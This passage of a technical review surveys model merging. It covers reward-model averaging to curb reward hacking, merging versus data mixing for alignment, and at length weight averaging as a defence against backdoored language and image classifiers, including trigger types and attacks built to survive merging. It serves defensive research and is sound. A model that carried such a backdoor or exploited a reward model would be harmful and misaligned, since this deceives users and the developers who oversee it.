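In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed two uses of averaging in reinforcement learning, called WARM and WARP. WARM averages reward models. A language model trained against a single reward model can learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by writing longer answers if the reward model overrates length. Reward models fine-tuned separately from the same base make partly different mistakes, so their average should be harder to exploit. The averaged model also takes no more compute to run than one reward model.

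WARP uses reinforcement learning to train several language models, called policies, from the same starting model. It merges them with SLERP, then moves the result part of the way back towards the starting model. Cohere used the last step for its code specialist, merging the model trained with reinforcement learning with its parent to keep training stable.

A later method, *GTR-Turbo* (2025), saves checkpoints during reinforcement learning, merges them with TIES, and uses the merged model as a teacher for the rest of the training. In a test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, the merged model was stronger and steadier than the latest checkpoint. Because the teacher comes from the run itself, developers don't need to train or pay for a separate one.

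### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness: mix the data or merge the models?

Training a model to be more harmless can make it less honest or less helpful. Developers usually handle this by adjusting the mix of training data. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared that approach with merging, starting from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models that already followed instructions. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups, such as honesty alone or helpfulness and harmlessness together. For merging, they trained one model on each group, and for data mixing, a single model on a selection from all ten datasets. Both approaches draw on the same datasets, so they should need broadly similar amounts of training compute.

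The table shows part of the results. Each figure is the percentage improvement over the original model, averaged over helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, proportions set by rules of thumb | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Mixed data, selected by a reward model | 7.68 | 1.21 |
| Mixed data, selected to reduce conflicts | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain average | 7.39 | 0.04 |
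| Task arithmetic | 2.83 | 0.60 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| TSV-Merge | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

RESM is Yang and colleagues' version of TSV-Merge. It gives more weight to models with unusually large changes in a layer and varies the number of patterns it keeps by layer. Of the 13 merging methods they tested, only RESM and TSV-Merge beat the best data mixture on both models.

Most of the Llama gain comes from one benchmark, OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. The original model scored 27.0 on it, so improvements on it are large in percentage terms. RESM reached 69.3 and the best data mixture 50.1. RESM also did better on honesty, at 58.2 against 55.6, but the data mixture was ahead on helpfulness, at 60.4 against 59.6. The data mixture also did better on SaladBench, a safety test, at 92.1 against 89.9, and RESM scored lower there than the original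 model. For Mistral, RESM was ahead on helpfulness and harmlessness and slightly behind on honesty. The study is good evidence that merging can reduce needless refusals, but weaker evidence that it is better than data mixing for alignment in general.

### When joint training is the better choice

In the older experiments with small language models, joint training clearly beat both RegMean and TIES. The gap has been much smaller in recent work on reinforcement learning, where the choice depends more on how much compute each method needs.

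Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained specialists in maths, science, coding, instruction following and tool use from two Qwen3 models. They merged the specialists by task arithmetic with λ = 0.6. They also tried joint reinforcement learning on mixed data, and on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and the specialist for that subject guides each token. The table gives each method's mean score on eight benchmarks and its total computation, including training the specialists where the method needs them.

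| Method | 4B score | 4B GPU-hours | 8B score | 8B GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.0 | – | 42.0 | – |
| Five separate specialists | 63.9 | 5,220 | 53.8 | 4,670 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 5,220 | 53.7 | 4,670 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 3,042 | 54.6 | 3,138 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 5,960 | 53.2 | 5,569 |

The average scores are close, but joint training took 33–42% less computation than training five specialists and merging them.

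Results varied more in individual subjects. On two sets of competition maths problems, the jointly trained 8B model beat the maths specialist by 6.5 and 7.3 points, and the merged model beat it by 2.2 and 3.4. The jointly trained model saw fewer maths problems than the specialist, but training on science and coding also improved its maths. Training on other subjects didn't help much with following instructions. On IFBench, the 4B specialist scored 49.0, the distilled model 47.3, the merged model 41.0 and the jointly trained model 39.8, so distillation kept most of the specialist's gain. Only 19% of the joint training data was about following instructions, and a larger share might have narrowed the jointly trained model's gap with the specialist.

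All three methods made the 4B model more likely to solve a maths problem on the first attempt, but none enabled it to solve problems it could not solve before. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the original model did about as well as the modified ones. None of the methods lowered its scores on separate tests of factual recall and long documents.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which used the same five subjects and a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, also found that joint training gave similar results to merging with less compute. Its headline figure is that joint training used 58.3% of the GPU-hours of separate training followed by distillation, which the paper counts as a form of merging. Compared with training specialists and merging their weights, joint training used about 64% of the GPU-hours (10,051 against 15,779). Joint training averaged 61.2 over nine benchmarks, distillation 61.6 and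 TIES 61.0, but a plain average of the specialists' weights scored only 53.7. A developer who tried only the plain average would have wrongly concluded that merging was far worse than joint training.

When the specialists trained for 200 steps each, to match the joint run's 1,000 steps together, joint training was 4.15 points better on average. The compute budgets weren't quite equal, though, because at half their original 400 steps the specialists would have used roughly 7,900 GPU-hours, less than the joint run.

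A team that has all the data and no specialists should therefore start with joint training, particularly if training on one subject improves performance in others. It will need to choose the proportions of data carefully and be able to score answers in every subject during the same run. Merging makes more sense when the specialists already exist, when different teams need to work separately, or when some of the data isn't available. These two comparisons used models with 4 to 8 billion weights and tasks whose answers a program can check, so the results could differ for larger models or for training on human preferences.

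If the merged model loses too much of an important skill, the next option is distillation from the specialists. This takes a lot of compute when each task has many steps, because the student has to work through the tasks itself. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) proposes training the student on records of the specialists' earlier work instead.

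## Averaging a poisoned model with others: the procedure and its results

In post-training, developers merge models they have trained themselves or at least trust. Arora and colleagues proposed in 2024 that someone who has downloaded a suspicious model could merge it with other downloaded models to weaken a possible backdoor. The procedure is short:

1. Take the suspect model.
2. Find other models that have the same architecture and do the same task. They can have backdoors of their own, as long as their triggers are different.
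3. Average the weights of all the models, counting each one equally.
4. Test the merged model.

The merge is Wortsman and colleagues' uniform soup, except that some of the models may be poisoned. It requires no training data or retraining, and the user doesn't have to know the trigger or which models are poisoned. But the user needs several compatible models. Two film-review classifiers are compatible if they share an architecture and a set of labels, but a film-review classifier and a news classifier are not.

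### The experiments

Arora and colleagues ran most of their tests on BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018. They fine-tuned it on four classification datasets and, for each one, chose a label that the attacker wants:

- SST-2: film reviews, with "negative" as the attacker's label.
- OLID: social media posts, with "not offensive" as the attacker's label, so that abuse passes a filter.
- AG News: news stories in four categories, with "sports" as the attacker's label.
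- QNLI: pairs of a question and a sentence, with "the sentence answers the question" as the attacker's label.

They planted five kinds of backdoor, each in a separate model.

| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| BadNet | One, three or five rare strings, such as "cf" or "tq" |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence, such as "I watched this movie" |
| Syntactic | An unusual sentence structure, which the attacker produces by paraphrasing |
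| LWS | A pattern of synonyms, such as "touches its mark" for "hits its mark" |
| BITE | Several ordinary words that already lean towards the attacker's label |

In the main experiments, 20% of the training examples were poisoned, and each model was trained for three passes through the data. A clean model was also trained for each dataset.

### The film-review test

The table gives attack success rates on SST-2 in percent. The second row is for each poisoned model averaged separately with the clean one. The next two rows are each for a single merged model, tested against all five triggers.

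| Models averaged | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| Poisoned model and clean model | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| All five poisoned models | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
| All five and the clean model | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
| Clean model alone | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

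For every 1,000 positive reviews with the BadNet trigger added, the poisoned model labels all 1,000 as negative. The clean model mislabels 86 of them, so the backdoor accounts for the other 914. After the poisoned model is averaged with one clean model, 593 reviews are still labelled negative. That is 507 more than for the clean model, so more than half of the backdoor's effect remains. Averaging all five poisoned models reduces the excess to 87 reviews, and averaging all six models reduces it to 41, or about 4% of the original effect.

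The most surprising result is that the merge of five poisoned models, with no clean model among them, still resists all five triggers fairly well. Because this merge has five models and the merge with a clean partner has only two, the result doesn't show that poisoned partners are better than clean ones. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 93.1% in every merge, about the same as for the poisoned models.

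The defence was least complete against LWS, where the six-model merge's rate was still 10.5 points above the clean model's. The merge's rate against BITE was higher, at 47.5%, but only 6.1 points above the clean model's.

### Other datasets and rival defences

Arora and colleagues compared the six-model average with four other defences, two of which work on the training data. ABL (anti-backdoor learning) picks out some examples that are probably poisoned and trains the model to unlearn them. Z-Defense looks for phrases that occur suspiciously often with one label and removes the training examples that contain them.

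The other two work on the inputs to a finished model. ONION uses a second language model, GPT-2 Large, to delete words that seem out of place. DAN compares the model's internal activations on each input with those on known clean examples and filters out inputs that look poisoned.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

| Defence | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
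|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 98.9 |
| ABL | 54.5 | 96.4 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Z-Defense | 39.6 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 35.5 |
| ONION | 81.5 | 88.8 | 57.7 | 88.5 |
| DAN | 29.4 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Averaging six models | 23.1 | 50.5 | 2.8 | 26.5 |
| Clean model, for comparison | 18.4 | 42.4 | 2.1 | 15.4 |

Across the four datasets, averaging lowered the mean rate from about 95% to 26%. Clean accuracy rose slightly on three datasets and fell by 0.6 points on QNLI.

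The success of defences that look for odd words or phrases depends heavily on the type of trigger. On SST-2, Z-Defense reduced the attack success rate of InsertSent to 3.0% but left that of LWS at 96.6%, because the synonyms LWS uses don't stand out as InsertSent's repeated phrase does. ONION left InsertSent at 99.8%. Averaging had no comparable failure on any of the four datasets.

DAN did better than averaging on OLID and QNLI. Its attack success rates there are lower than the clean model's, which is possible because DAN is a filter and can discard a triggered input before it counts as a success for the attacker. A merged model has to label every input and makes some ordinary mistakes. DAN was also given the exact number of poisoned test inputs, which a real user wouldn't have. Even so, BITE still succeeded 79.9% of the time on SST-2 and 74.9% on AG News.

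Relative to a clean model, averaging did worse on QNLI than on OLID. QNLI's attack success rate was on average 11.1 points above the clean model's. Under the InsertSent attack, it was 28.9%, compared with 11.7% for the clean model. OLID had the highest rate after averaging, 50.5%, but a clean model already scores 42.4%.

### Variations that made little difference

An attacker may poison much less than 20% of the data. For LWS on SST-2, the merged model's attack success rate was 26.8% when 1% of the examples were poisoned and 32.0% when 20% were. Arora and colleagues also merged 200 random combinations of models with different poisoning rates, and the merged models' attack success rates stayed close to the clean model's.

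Larger models gave similar results. With BadNet on SST-2, the rate after merging was 8.1% for RoBERTa-Large, 7.0% for Llama 2 7B and 5.0% for Mistral 7B. For Llama and Mistral, Arora and colleagues trained only small LoRA adapters on some of the attention weight matrices, so nearly all the weights were identical across the models before merging. Those two results may not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

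The merging method also made little difference with six models. The average rate on SST-2 was 23.1% for the plain average, 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES. The TIES result is somewhat unexpected, because TIES can keep a change found in only one model at full size. Later tests found that TIES is a poor choice when there are fewer models to merge.

### Partners from other datasets

In the film-review test, the clean model was ideal for merging because it was trained on the same dataset and with the same settings as the poisoned models. A real user is more likely to find models trained on other data, so Arora and colleagues trained clean models on longer film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon. They averaged these with each poisoned SST-2 model. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and clean accuracy for the merges with the BadNet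 model.

| Clean models added | BadNet | InsertSent | LWS | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| Yelp | 84.8 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 91.3 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 68.8 | 91.7 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8 | 30.5 | 62.0 | 91.0 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8 | 10.5 | 49.0 | 91.4 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 44.7 | 91.2 |
| All three | 13.1 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 91.1 |

Adding the IMDB model had almost no effect on BadNet or InsertSent, even though the model was clean and its subject was the closest to SST-2. Someone who saw the merged model's 91.5% clean accuracy could easily conclude that the merge had worked. Adding all three models brought the attack success rates nearly as low as in the six-model merge, with clean accuracy 1.4 points lower than the original BadNet model's.

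In a more realistic test, they took eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, without knowing how these had been trained, and merged each poisoned model with each of the 28 possible pairs. The attack success rate fell sharply, and for BITE it fell close to the clean model's. This is probably the best evidence that the defence can work outside a controlled experiment, at least for a small model with many public versions.

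### Longer training on the poisoned data

Averaging also helps less if the poisoned model has trained for longer. When Arora and colleagues averaged a poisoned model trained for nine passes through the data with a clean one trained for three, the attack success rate was still 67.3%, much higher than for the other combinations of three, six and nine passes.

An attacker can easily train for longer, so this would be a serious weakness if it persisted with more models. The researchers checked by merging all six models in 200 random combinations of training lengths. The rates varied somewhat but stayed near the clean model's. In most of these combinations, the partners' training lengths also differ, so the test doesn't isolate the worst case, in which only the suspect has trained for longer.

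### Tampered weights and models that follow instructions

All of these backdoors came from poisoned training data. Arora and colleagues also tested RIPPLEs, an attack that tampers with the weights of a pre-trained model so that the backdoor survives when someone else fine-tunes it on clean data. They made three such models, fine-tuned them on clean SST-2 reviews and merged them with the models poisoned through their training data. Merging neutralised the RIPPLEs backdoor. RIPPLEs is only one way of tampering with weights, and Arora and colleagues leave the question of whether merging defends against weight tampering more generally to future work.

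They then tried language models that follow instructions, merging one poisoned model with one clean model for each of three backdoors.

| Backdoor | Poisoned model | Merged model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase makes the model judge text as positive | 92% | 18% | 15% |
| A trigger phrase makes it write a harmful string chosen by the attacker | 98.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Its answers mention McDonald's more often | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

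Averaging with one clean model was enough here, unlike in the film-review test. The researchers downloaded the poisoned models for the second backdoor from a 2023 competition on detecting backdoors, and knew few details of how those models had been made. The third backdoor was weak even before averaging, so its result is weak evidence.

The second experiment also included four tests of general ability, and the merged model scored between the poisoned and clean models on all of them. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the poisoned model scored 50.0, the merged model 55.5 and the clean model 61.8. Merging therefore repaired about half of the damage the attack had done to this ability, but a user who had the clean model would have been better off using it alone.

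### Later tests by the same group

In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested equal averaging again as a baseline for a new method. Four of the five researchers had worked on the original paper, so this isn't an independent replication. The team is more critical of averaging this time, and writes that it typically needs three to six models.

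Their results for RoBERTa-Large on SST-2 support this. The table gives attack success rates for the BadNet trigger, for which a clean model scored 4.1%. Hidden-Killer is another name for the Syntactic attack.

| Merged with the BadNet model | BadNet rate |
|---|---|
| Clean model | 39.3% |
| InsertSent model | 56.3% |
| Hidden-Killer model | 63.9% |
| LWS model | 74.0% |
| InsertSent and LWS models | 9.5% |
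| InsertSent and Hidden-Killer models | 5.9% |
| LWS and Hidden-Killer models | 10.8% |

Averaging three models worked far better than averaging two. Two-model averages also gave poor results on other datasets. When a BadNet model was averaged with a clean one, the attack success rate was still 47.8% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 65.4% on AG News.

TIES did much worse than averaging in these small merges. With a clean partner model, it left BadNet at 69.2% on SST-2 and 87.4% on AG News. So the finding that the merging method hardly matters seems to hold only when enough models are merged.

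Li and colleagues also tested models that share a backdoor. Merging two BadNet models with two InsertSent models gave rates of 56.3% and 7.4%, the same as merging one of each. A user who downloads four models trained on the same poisoned dataset may therefore get no more protection than from two, or none if they all have the same backdoor.

Image classifiers were easier to repair. For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, averaging a BadNet model with one poisoned by WaNet, which slightly warps the image, gave attack success rates of 13.7% for BadNet and 10.6% for WaNet. A clean model scored about 10% on both. But averaging the BadNet model with one poisoned by PhysicalBA, which uses an object as its trigger, left both rates near 40%.

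### Newer and larger language models

Two other groups have tested merging on language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, again as part of work on their own methods. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made models answer with fixed false or hateful statements. The triggers included typing errors, repeated words and phrases. The group then applied Arora and colleagues' defence and measured perplexity on simple stories.

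| Model | Attack success before | After merging | Perplexity before | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 20.2% | 5.7 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 25.1% | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.5% | 27.2% | 5.5 | 13.1 |

A clean model should almost never produce these statements, so nearly all of the remaining 20–27% is probably due to the backdoor. This result is weaker than what Arora and colleagues got with Llama 2 and Mistral. Perplexity also rose a lot, although accuracy on ordinary trivia questions fell only for Llama 3, by 3 points.

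These numbers call for caution because Rachapudi and colleagues describe the defence only as combining several clean models, so it is hard to tell whether they chose good models for it. The model sizes are also uncertain, since they list the Llama and Qwen models above in their table but name versions with about a billion weights in their text.

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) got much better results from a related procedure. They fine-tuned one clean model on a tenth of the clean data and merged it with the poisoned model using SLERP. On SST-2, they tested five attacks, four of which tamper with the weights, on each of GPT2-XL, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B. Merging alone reduced the attack success rates from 57–100% to 0–9.1%.

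This is evidence that merging can remove backdoors planted by editing weights, a kind Arora and colleagues had barely tested. But some of these attacks had badly damaged the model, which makes a low attack success rate less impressive. After an attack called ROME, GPT2-XL classified only 57.9% of ordinary reviews correctly, and merging raised this to just 60.0%, not far above guessing.

Chen and colleagues also compared merging methods on Llama 2, this time adding dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt. On a score that combines clean accuracy with a low attack success rate, a weighted average of the two models did as well as SLERP. TIES did worst, and left one backdoor in a chat model with an attack success rate of 36.5%. The team chose SLERP for their main tests because the weighted average was less stable across models.

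### What "free lunch" leaves out

The abstract of the original paper, *Here's a Free Lunch*, calls the protection "a cost-free bonus" for people who already merge models to improve performance. Merging takes little computation, and Li and colleagues measured about 10 seconds for two models.

Finding the models can be much harder. There are plenty of public sentiment classifiers based on BERT, but there may be none for a specialised task or an unusual base model. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for training their own clean model to average with the poisoned one. This requires clean data and 20 to 35 minutes of training, which removes part of the defence's appeal.

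Merging can also remove things the owner wants to keep. Some developers train a watermark into a model, such as a secret input that produces a fixed reply, to prove later that the model is theirs. Such a watermark works the same way as a backdoor, and Rachapudi and colleagues found that averaging destroyed it in all three of their models. Averaging could also weaken a useful skill that only the suspect model has. The main classification tests couldn't detect this because every model in them had learned the same task.

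A user who has another model that is known to be clean and does the task equally well has little reason to keep the suspect model. Averaging is most useful to someone who has several models for a task, can't tell which are poisoned, and has reason to think they don't all come from the same source.

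## Why averaging weakens a backdoor, and when it does not

Arora and colleagues suggest that averaging works because only a minority of the merged models contain the backdoor. They leave the theory to later work, but basic arithmetic explains the effect and predicts several cases in which averaging should fail.

### The dilution argument

Suppose n models start from the same base weights θ₀ and learn the same task. To keep things simple, suppose that learning the task makes the same change t in every model, and that one model also has a backdoor change b. The poisoned model's weights are θ₀ + t + b, and the other n − 1 models have weights θ₀ + t. The average is

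[(n − 1)(θ₀ + t) + (θ₀ + t + b)] / n = θ₀ + t + b/n.

When only one of n models has the backdoor, averaging them shrinks the backdoor change to 1/n of its size but keeps the full task change, which every model shares. For example, suppose a weight is 0.20 in the base model, the task raises it by 0.10, and the backdoor raises it by another 0.30. The averaged weight is then 0.30 + 0.30/n.

| Models averaged | Backdoor change left | Merged weight |
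|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model alone | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A clean model has 0.30 at this position, so the merged weight gets closer to the clean value as n grows.

The other models can have backdoors of their own. If each model has a different backdoor, the average is θ₀ + t + (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n, and every backdoor shrinks to 1/n of its original size. This would explain why a merge of five poisoned film-review models resisted all five triggers.

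In practice, t differs between models even when they learn the same task. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.56 between such models' task vectors on three image datasets, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. Averaging therefore also shrinks the part of t that is specific to each training run, but results from model soups suggest that a model can lose this part without losing accuracy.

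Averaging never removes b completely. Li and colleagues compared averaging two poisoned models with taking some components whole from one and the rest from the other. They proved that, on average, these mixtures are at least as far from the poisoned models' behaviour as the weight average is. The proof covers only simplified networks without functions such as ReLU.

### Why a sixth of a backdoor may do almost nothing

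If a backdoor's effect were proportional to its size, averaging six models would leave about 17% of the effect. In the film-review test, averaging left only about 4% of BadNet's effect. So the argument also depends on attack success falling faster than b.

Pawlak and colleagues tested this with CLIP image classifiers, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 or on 100 classes from ImageNet. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the image. They subtracted a clean model's weights from those of a poisoned model trained on the same task, and called the difference a backdoor vector. This is b in the formula above. They then added it to the clean model at different strengths:

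θ(clean) + s·b.

Multiplying the difference between the poisoned and clean weights by s and adding the result to the clean weights gives the poisoned model at s = 1. At s = 1/n, it gives the average of the poisoned model and n − 1 copies of the clean one. As s increased, the attack success rate rose sharply while accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

Their merges show how steep the rise can be. When they averaged one poisoned model with nine clean ones, a backdoor with an ordinary fixed patch had an attack success rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on ImageNet. Their stronger version of this backdoor had rates of 12.2% and 29.5% with ten models and a merging coefficient of 0.1. With six models and a coefficient of 0.2, both rates were 100%, and clean accuracy was less than 1 point lower. The number of clean models also differed, so doubling the coefficient may not explain the whole difference.

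A likely reason for the steep rise is that a classifier outputs only the class with the highest score. As an invented example, suppose the correct class leads the attacker's class by 4 to 8 points, depending on the image. The trigger adds 20 points to the attacker's class in the poisoned model, and we assume this bonus shrinks in proportion to b. Averaging two models leaves a bonus of 10, which still changes the answer on every image. With three models the bonus is 6.7, which changes the answer on some images, and with six it is 3.3, which changes none. Images without the trigger get no bonus, so their labels stay the same throughout.

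How many models must be averaged to remove a backdoor depends on the backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded 91.67% of the time when two language models were averaged equally. The rate was above 87% with three models and fell to 0% with seven.

### Several copies of a backdoor, or a larger one

If k of the n models have the same backdoor, the average contains kb/n. Two poisoned models out of four leave b/2, just as one out of two does. This matches Li and colleagues' results with duplicated backdoors and explains why the defence requires any other poisoned models to have different triggers.

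Averaging may not weaken backdoors even when their triggers differ, because one backdoor can strengthen another. When Pawlak and colleagues added a second backdoor vector to a model, the first backdoor often became more effective. The effect was strong when the two patches were in different places or came from different random seeds, and weaker when the backdoors had different target classes or datasets. A backdoor with a small patch strengthened one with a larger patch much more than the reverse.

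Diluting a larger b takes more models. If the backdoor change is 3b instead of b, averaging six models leaves 3b/6, or b/2, the same as averaging two models when the change is b. This may be why averaging worked badly when the poisoned model had trained for three times as long as its clean partner. But Arora and colleagues didn't report the size of the backdoor change, and longer training also changes t.

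### Models with different tasks

When each model has learned a different task, the average is

θ₀ + (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)/n + b/n.

Every skill now shrinks as much as the backdoor does. A developer who wants the skills back will usually raise the merging coefficient λ, which gives

θ₀ + λ(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) + λb.

The size of the backdoor change now depends on λ instead of the number of models. At λ = 0.4, the merged model contains 40% of b whether the developer merges six models or sixty.

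Pawlak and colleagues compared the two situations using one poisoned model, five clean models and λ = 0.2. They tested the fixed patch and BadMerging, a published attack designed to survive merging. The table gives attack success rates in percent for each dataset used to train the poisoned model.

| Backdoor | Same task, CIFAR-100 | Different tasks, CIFAR-100 | Same task, ImageNet | Different tasks, ImageNet |
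|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| BadMerging | 34.9 | 99.9 | 97.0 | 99.9 |

Merging still defeated the fixed patch when the tasks differed, so a fifth of this backdoor was too little whether the other models shared its task or not. BadMerging on CIFAR-100 was far more successful when the other models had different tasks, even though λ was the same. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this to task vectors from different tasks being nearly at right angles, so that the other models interfere less with the attack.

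Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, also merged six image classifiers trained for different tasks, one of them poisoned with BadMerging. The separate classifiers averaged 83.2% accuracy on their own tasks, while the merged model averaged 63.6%. Merging did not stop the attack, which still succeeded 98.4% of the time.

### Weaknesses in the base model

The dilution formula leaves θ₀ at full strength for any n. If the base model already reacts badly to some pattern, every model fine-tuned from it may have the same weakness, and averaging them doesn't dilute it.

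Pawlak and colleagues call a trigger inherent if it exploits a weakness like this, and injected if it is a fixed pattern that works only because the attacker trained a model to respond to it. BadMerging uses inherent triggers. When Pawlak and colleagues tested both kinds on merges of only clean models, injected triggers had no effect, but inherent triggers still worked. Adding more models made the inherent triggers less effective when the models shared a task, but not when the tasks differed. An attack with an inherent trigger can therefore succeed even when a user has excluded every poisoned model.

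Zhu and colleagues' results also show this weakness. The attack on their six-model merge targeted car photographs, although the poisoned model had been trained on CIFAR-100. Their clean car classifier, tested alone, already assigned 79.3% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

The weakness depends on the base model. With ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, the clean car classifier's rate was only 0.4%. After merging it was 85.0%, so the poisoned model must have contributed most of the effect. Pawlak and colleagues found much lower rates for BadMerging on other image models when they averaged one poisoned model with nine clean ones trained on the same task:

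| Image model | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 11.0% | 4.0% |

They suspect that ViT-L/14 resists the attack because it cuts images into squares 14 pixels wide, too small to contain the 22-pixel trigger. Zhu and colleagues' 85.0% result suggests that this protection is unreliable when the merged models have different tasks.

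Inherent triggers also produce more similar backdoor vectors. The table gives the cosine similarities that Pawlak and colleagues measured on three datasets, the last of which contains small ImageNet-style pictures.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Two backdoor vectors, inherent triggers | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
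| Two backdoor vectors, injected triggers | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| One backdoor vector of each kind | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Some of this similarity may come from the subtraction itself, because subtracting the same clean model from two backdoored models makes the resulting vectors more alike. If training changed all three models by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the subtraction alone would give a similarity of 0.5. The gap between inherent and injected triggers is harder to explain this way, provided both were calculated the same way.

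Averaging weakens backdoors less when they are similar. If two backdoor vectors have equal length and a similarity of c, their average keeps (1 + c)/2 of the change in the first one's direction. For c = 0.72 that is 86%, compared with 50% when the other model is clean. These figures are calculated from measured similarities, and the real test is how the merged model responds to the trigger. But they suggest that averaging would give little protection when attackers exploit the same weakness in a base model.

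### Merging methods that keep a lone change

TIES averages only the changes that survive its trimming and sign steps, so it can keep a change made by only one model at full size. It should therefore avoid diluting a backdoor wherever the backdoor uses weights that the other models leave unchanged.

TIES did better than averaging in some tests and worse in others. With Arora and colleagues' six models, it did slightly better on three of the four text datasets and slightly worse on the fourth. Those models had all trained on the same dataset, so many of the weights that a backdoor used had probably changed in the other models too. When Arora and colleagues merged poisoned film-review models with clean models trained on other reviews, TIES did worse than averaging. It also did much worse than averaging in Li and colleagues' two-model merges.

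Pawlak and colleagues used TIES to merge one poisoned image classifier with nine clean ones. The fixed-patch attack still almost always failed, with success rates of 0.2% and 0.3%. TIES raised BadMerging's success rate from 27.3% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 84.0% to 67.4% on ImageNet.

This test may not show what TIES does in its original form. Pawlak and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, which they probably applied to the sum of the surviving changes rather than their average. Applying it to the average would have kept the merged model very close to the base model, yet its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 87.8%, not far below the 89.7% from plain averaging. If they did use the sum, a change found only in the poisoned model still shrinks to a tenth of its size.

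Zhu and colleagues compared four methods on their six-task merge. DELLA, like DARE, drops changes at random but takes their size into account. The last column is the share of images from the other tasks whose label changed when the trigger was added.

| Merging method | Attack success rate | Labels changed on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.4% | 70.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 98.4% | 69.6% |
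| TIES | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| DELLA | 99.8% | 80.4% |

The attack success rates are all too close to 100% to distinguish the methods. The changed labels fit the idea that TIES preserves more of the backdoor, though differences in the overall strength of the merge could also explain them. On this evidence, the plain average is the better choice for someone merging mainly for protection, especially with few models or with models trained on different data.

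### Attackers who expect a merge

Most of the evidence for averaging as a defence comes from backdoors that weren't designed to survive it. Attackers can design backdoors to survive merging, even without knowing which other models a developer will use. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, two such attacks succeeded between 86.1% and 100% of the time in undefended merges, across three sets of six tasks. When two of the six models were poisoned with different targets, the backdoors succeeded 89.5% and 94.3% of the time. These figures are for image classifiers merged by task arithmetic, which is a harder setting for the defender than averaging many models trained on the same task.

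Other backdoors appear only after the merge, which the dilution argument doesn't account for. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on image classifiers, BERT models and large language models, using 12 datasets. The attack did no better than random guessing on any of the models before merging, but its success rate was close to 100% afterwards. Even well-informed detection methods found nothing wrong with the separate models, so checking each model before a merge can't rule out this kind of attack.

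### Diluting the training data instead

Clean training data may not dilute a backdoor the way merging in clean models does. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference to theirs. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data doesn't produce on its own.

In the main experiment, a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German, and it then continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The 5,000 lists were then mixed with 100,000 that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never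 when it didn't.

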